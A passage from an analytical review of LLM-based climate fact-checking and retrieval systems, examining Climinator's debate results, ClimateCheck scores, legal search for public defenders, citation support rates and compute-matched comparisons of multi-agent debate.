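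The team also rewrote the mediator's prompt for this test. They removed the parts that cast the mediator as a climate scientist, described all the documents as trustworthy and ranked the collections. They also made the instruction to ask questions firmer, so that the mediator "must" ask them when the advocates disagree. The preprint doesn't include a run with the new prompt but without the NIPCC advocate, so some of the extra questions may be due to the prompt.

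With the NIPCC advocate added to the original four, accuracy was 83.53% after the first round and 95.29% after the second. With only the IPCC and NIPCC advocates, it rose from 58.24% to 95.29%. Leippold and colleagues take this as evidence that debate makes the system robust, since it ended near the scientific consensus even when one of its two advocates represented climate denial.

Accuracy rose between the rounds mostly because the team counted a follow-up question as a wrong answer. In the first round with two advocates, the mediator settled 104 claims, 99 of them correctly, and left the rest undecided. After the second round, it had 162 right and eight wrong. Even if the debate corrected all five early mistakes, 58 of the 63 additional right answers came from claims that had no verdict before. The second round showed that the mediator could settle most disputed claims correctly, but there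 is little evidence in these figures that it corrected wrong verdicts.

Adding an advocate based on the NIPCC, the climate-denial source, made Climinator slightly less accurate. Its final score was three claims lower than without the NIPCC and only six above the baseline. The number of true claims it recognised fell from 12 of 14 to 11 with five advocates and 10 with two.

### Evidence or training

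According to Stammbach and his colleagues, the verdicts returned to the consensus because repeated questioning brings out the better evidence. The IPCC advocate had solid passages to cite, and someone who weighed them fairly against the NIPCC reports would usually side with the IPCC. The drought example in the preprint fits this explanation. The NIPCC claimed that droughts have not become more frequent or intense and that rising CO2 helps plants use water. After a second round, Climinator rejected the claim about droughts and accepted most of the claim about CO2.

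But GPT-4 may have drawn the answers from its training. Without any documents, it had judged 160 of the 170 claims correctly, only two fewer than the system did after the debate. A mediator that ignored the arguments and relied on its training would therefore have scored almost as well. The mediator was told to be neutral, but it still had that training, and the advocates' citations still named their sources. Leippold and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 generally agrees with the scientific consensus, and they changed the mediator's prompt for that reason.

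Other experiments make this explanation more plausible. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had LLMs play people exchanging opinions. The simulated people moved towards accurate information and agreed with the science, so they poorly represented people who resist the consensus on climate change. Their opinions split only when the researchers prompted them to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) still has to address this problem, and gives each simulated person an explicit set of beliefs so that the model's own biases don't determine the outcome.

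LLMs may also agree too readily. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), simulated speakers drifted towards agreeing with whatever statement they were discussing. That tendency alone can't explain Climinator's result, because agreeing with the claims would have produced more "correct" verdicts, and most were "incorrect". The speakers also accepted opposing views more often than they rejected them. A similar tendency could explain why Climinator's advocates stopped disagreeing, but not why the denial side lost.

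GPT-4's training probably explains much of the result, since the model scored well without documents. The preprint doesn't report which advocates changed their verdicts or why, so the question remains open. A better test would use claims whose answers GPT-4 could not have learned, such as claims about findings published after its training ended, and give one advocate good evidence and the other bad. If the mediator still chose well, its success could be attributed to the evidence.

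### The denial source's own claims

In a final experiment, the team gave the NIPCC advocate 81 claims from the NIPCC's executive summary. It answered "not enough information" on 58 and called none of the 81 "correct". Leippold and colleagues find this puzzling but also "revealing about the missing soundness of climate skepticism".

A weak source is a poor explanation for an NEI verdict, because the advocate's task was to judge claims against its own collection, and a report that asserts something supports that assertion, even if the report is wrong. If the collection includes the executive summary, a working search should have found the passage that each claim came from, so a search failure seems at least as likely. The claims may have lost context when the team extracted them, or the search may have returned other passages on the same subject. GPT-4 may also have received the right passage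 but not counted a bare assertion as evidence. The team could distinguish these cases by reading what the search returned for the 58 claims, but the preprint reports no such check.

The other 23 verdicts suggest a problem besides search. Only four were "mostly accurate". The remaining 19 were labels such as "misleading", "lacks context" and "incorrect", although the advocate had been prompted to argue as a denier from its own source. GPT-4's training may well have overridden both the documents and the role. Those verdicts may be closer to the truth than the NIPCC's claims, but they don't faithfully represent the collection. The advocate could also override a reliable source from memory.

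## Later tests of grounded answers and climate fact-checking

ChatClimate's team graded its answers to only 13 questions, and Climinator got only a few more claims right than always giving the same answer would have. Neither team measured how often its search found the right passages or how many citations supported their sentences, and neither compared its system with a single model given the same computing budget. Other researchers have since tested all of this on other systems and found that search misses many relevant passages, retrieval adds little accuracy to a strong model, and many citations don't support the text. Nobody appears to have directly repeated the ChatClimate or Climinator experiments.

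### Matching climate claims to abstracts

ClimateCheck is a public competition for systems that check social media claims about climate change against scientific abstracts. For each claim, a system picks the five most relevant abstracts from a fixed collection, then labels each one as supporting the claim, refuting it or not having enough information (NEI). *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 958 claims and 4,927 hand-labelled claim-abstract pairs.

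The organisers measured search with Recall@5, the share of known relevant abstracts in a system's top five results. The best 2026 entry, ClimateSense, reached 44%, slightly below the 2025 winner's 45% on the same test. These scores are better than they sound because the test set has about six relevant abstracts for each claim that has any, so even a perfect top five would often leave some out.

Recall@5 also doesn't count good abstracts that nobody has labelled, and annotators can't label every abstract against every claim. The team that came last had a Recall@5 of 9%, but on average more than four of its five abstracts per claim were unlabelled. Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore scored the unlabelled abstracts automatically. They averaged two numbers: how closely an abstract's facts match those in the most similar labelled abstract, and how confidently a trained classifier gives the expected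 label. On this score, the last-placed team came first, with 0.67 against 0.55–0.61 for the others.

The organisers conclude that this team lost points in the official score for finding evidence that nobody had judged. That is probably right, but the automatic score counts only the best abstract for each claim. This team had about four unlabelled abstracts while the others had about two, so some of its lead could come from having more chances to score well.

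In the second step, the systems often labelled weak evidence as support. ClimateSense marked 27% of the NEI pairs as "supports", and a system from the German research centre DFKI marked 48%. The DFKI system also labelled 39% of the refuting abstracts as supporting the claim. The older system that Stammbach and his co-authors tested had the opposite fault and returned NEI far too often. The newer fault is more dangerous because a reader may see a false claim confirmed with a real citation.

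The organisers also labelled each claim by the kind of argument it makes. In the two systems they compared, search worked well for every kind, but some kinds were much harder to refute. Claims that the impacts of climate change are not bad were the easiest, while the hardest were claims that climate solutions won't work and claims that climate science or the climate movement is unreliable. Many claims about solutions are about economics or values, which can't be settled with an abstract alone. When a claim attacks the science, the evidence against it comes from the same source it attacks.

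### Real users' searches

Stammbach's recent work with public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, tests search with real professional queries. New Jersey's public defender office first tried Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents the user supplies, much as ChatClimate answers from AR6. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that experienced defenders gave it 100 queries and found problems in 66% of the answers. The problems included made-up or incorrect references, missed legal nuances, and incomplete or wordy text. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for each problem, so it doesn't show how many answers contained hallucinations.

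The team instead built a search tool that returns passages from the office's past briefs. An LLM adds only a short summary to help the defender decide which briefs to open. This fits Stammbach's view that errors matter less in search results than in finished answers.

For a public benchmark, the team took 170 of the defenders' queries and marked 543 relevant paragraphs in a collection of 96,032. The best of eight embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had a Recall@5 of 37%. The limit of five results explains little of this low score, since each query has only about three relevant paragraphs on average. Incomplete labels may explain more, because the team reviewed at most seven candidates per query. An independent annotator's agreement with the team on relevance was also only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

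One failed query was "reverse 404b", a rule that lets the defence bring up another person's past acts to clear its client. The search returned only passages about the ordinary 404(b) rule, which prosecutors typically use against defendants. ChatClimate's outdated answer about 1.5°C is a similar case.

Training the search models on existing legal benchmarks, or on queries an LLM had generated with little guidance, made them worse at the defenders' queries. The team got better results by training an LLM on the defenders' real queries, using it to generate new ones and filtering out weak examples. They also expanded each query with a short legal analysis. With these changes, the small E5-large-v2 model improved from 27% to 36%, nearly level with the much larger Qwen model. ChatClimate's team used a general-purpose embedding model and didn't report a search test. Testing its search on a few hundred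 user questions with the right AR6 passages marked would show how much it misses.

In an outside test of ChatClimate in autumn 2023, described in *Common errors in Generative AI systems used for knowledge extraction*, Havlik and Pias (2024) asked it to list all the indicators in AR6. The hybrid GPT-4 version cited page 26 of one chapter and replied that the passages didn't list them, although page 27 has a detailed list. The question was awkward because they asked for "key performance indicators" and the list is of indicators of the state of the climate. The reply was faithful to its passages, but a user could easily conclude from it that AR6 has no such list.

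### Accuracy with and without retrieval

ChatClimate's graders gave each answer a single accuracy score. In the same year, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) graded the presentation of answers separately from the soundness of their content in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*. They found a significant gap between the two in the models of the time.

By 2025, the content of models' answers was much better, but their references were still unreliable. *CLINB* tested six models, without search, on questions from ChatClimate's users. It compared their answers with ones written by people, mostly PhD students and postdocs, who had web search and the help of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An LLM judge, using grading guides edited by climate scientists, ranked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 well above the assisted answers. Human experts preferred the assisted answers to GPT-5's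 overall but rated GPT-5 higher for knowledge. Between 10% and 25% of the models' references were hallucinated.

The most direct recent comparison with and without retrieval is from fusion research. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) used 250 expert-written questions about compressing fuel until it ignites, and three LLMs judged the answers. With retrieval, the smaller Gemma 4 improved from 34.7% to as much as 49.4%. GPT-5.4, a strong model though no longer OpenAI's best, went from 63.2% to at most 64.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. About half the questions asked for a calculation or a derivation, which requires more than finding the right passage. Retrieval might help a strong model more on questions that mainly require looking something up.

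Small models don't always benefit from retrieval either. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a test of older open models on biomedical questions, Mistral-7B was 75.7% accurate without retrieval and 68.6–72.3% with it. Retrieval changed the larger models' scores by no more than one or two points.

When a strong model answers questions about established science, the main value of retrieval is probably that readers can check where the answer came from. Retrieval is still necessary for facts newer than the model's training, but none of these tests focused on such facts.

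### Whether citations support the text

Traceability is only useful if the sources support the text. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program fetched each cited page, and an LLM judged whether it supported the sentence that cited it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

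These figures may be too harsh, because the judge failed a sentence when it was uncertain about the facts, and the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes, because the success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which 130 queries could not produce.

When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Longer reports with more sentences per citation could also have lowered the scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. ChatClimate's increase from 5 to 15 passages was far smaller, but these results are a reason to check citations as well as accuracy when choosing how many passages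 to retrieve (top-k).

Climinator's mediator reads what the advocates wrote about their sources, which adds a step where errors can arise. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems that pass text from one model to another. Steps that summarised or quoted a single document had errors in 1–15% of the sampled sentences, but the rate was 62% when Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the documents from a search. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the model that assembled the report. Most of that model's errors were missing or incomplete citations, but about 31% were hallucinations. The team classified the errors with an LLM, which matched the human labels on 38 of 50 sentences.

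Two simple changes raised the share of claims with full citation support by about five points. One was replacing another model's notes with the original snippets. Climinator could likewise show its mediator the original passages. That might keep the mediator from misreporting an advocate's verdict, as it may have done in the Al Jaber example.

### Debate at equal cost

Several models working together use more computation than one, so a fair test allows the single model a similar amount. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Every system read the same evidence, mixed with irrelevant passages, and none could search.

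They compared a single judge, a majority vote over five readings by the same judge, and a "Tribunal". In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges each one without knowing which side it was meant to help, and fixed rules determine the verdict. These are the results with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, in every role:

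| System | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of those correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

The Tribunal lost mainly because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge got right. Its rules also almost prevent it from answering "conflicting evidence", which was the right verdict for 45 claims. Without those claims, the vote still wins by 190 to 164. When the team used the Tribunal's verdict where it had one and the single judge's otherwise, the total was 195, which was about the same as the vote's total and came at a similar cost.

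Other comparisons mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer on three of the four tasks but never beat a majority vote over nine separate answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela found that one model did at least as well as several on multi-step questions with the same thinking budget. The exception was very small budgets. In *PACE* (2026), debate led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, where the reasoning was cut short, but trailed by 2.3 to 3.5 points at 1,000 tokens or more.

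*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite, with debate scoring 70.0% on a broad knowledge test and repeated sampling scoring 68.7% at a comparable cost. Pavlíček and colleagues note that this difference is within the study's margin of uncertainty.

These results cast more doubt on Climinator's debate step than on its separate searches, because the Tribunal's roles all receive the same passages, while each Climinator advocate can retrieve evidence that the others lack. A fair test would give one model the passages from all four searches, take a majority vote over several runs, and compare the result with the mediator's, using the same amount of computation for both.

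### Policy questions

The kinds of failure in these studies are likely to carry over to policy information, because near-miss passages and unsupported citations turned up in very different subjects. The exact scores depend on the task and the labels. How much retrieval improves accuracy also depends on what the model's training data covered, and a strong model's data will cover basic physics better than a regulation from last month.

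The IPCC's reports are a good starting collection. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that AR6 closely matches the topics people ask about, but that questions about public awareness and communication need other sources. Answers to policy questions also need to reflect what is still in force. Stammbach and colleagues decided against searching case law alone partly because higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and a search can return those decisions as if they were still valid. Their tool therefore includes internal documents and public directives with alerts about overturned cases. A climate policy assistant would need similar information about repealed laws and revised targets.

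Some policy claims are hard to check even with current documents. Claims that climate solutions won't work were among the hardest for the ClimateCheck systems to refute, and many policy arguments take this form. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest identifying the kind of claim first and, if abstracts are poorly suited to checking it, using other types of evidence or sending the claim to a person. None of the competing teams tried this.
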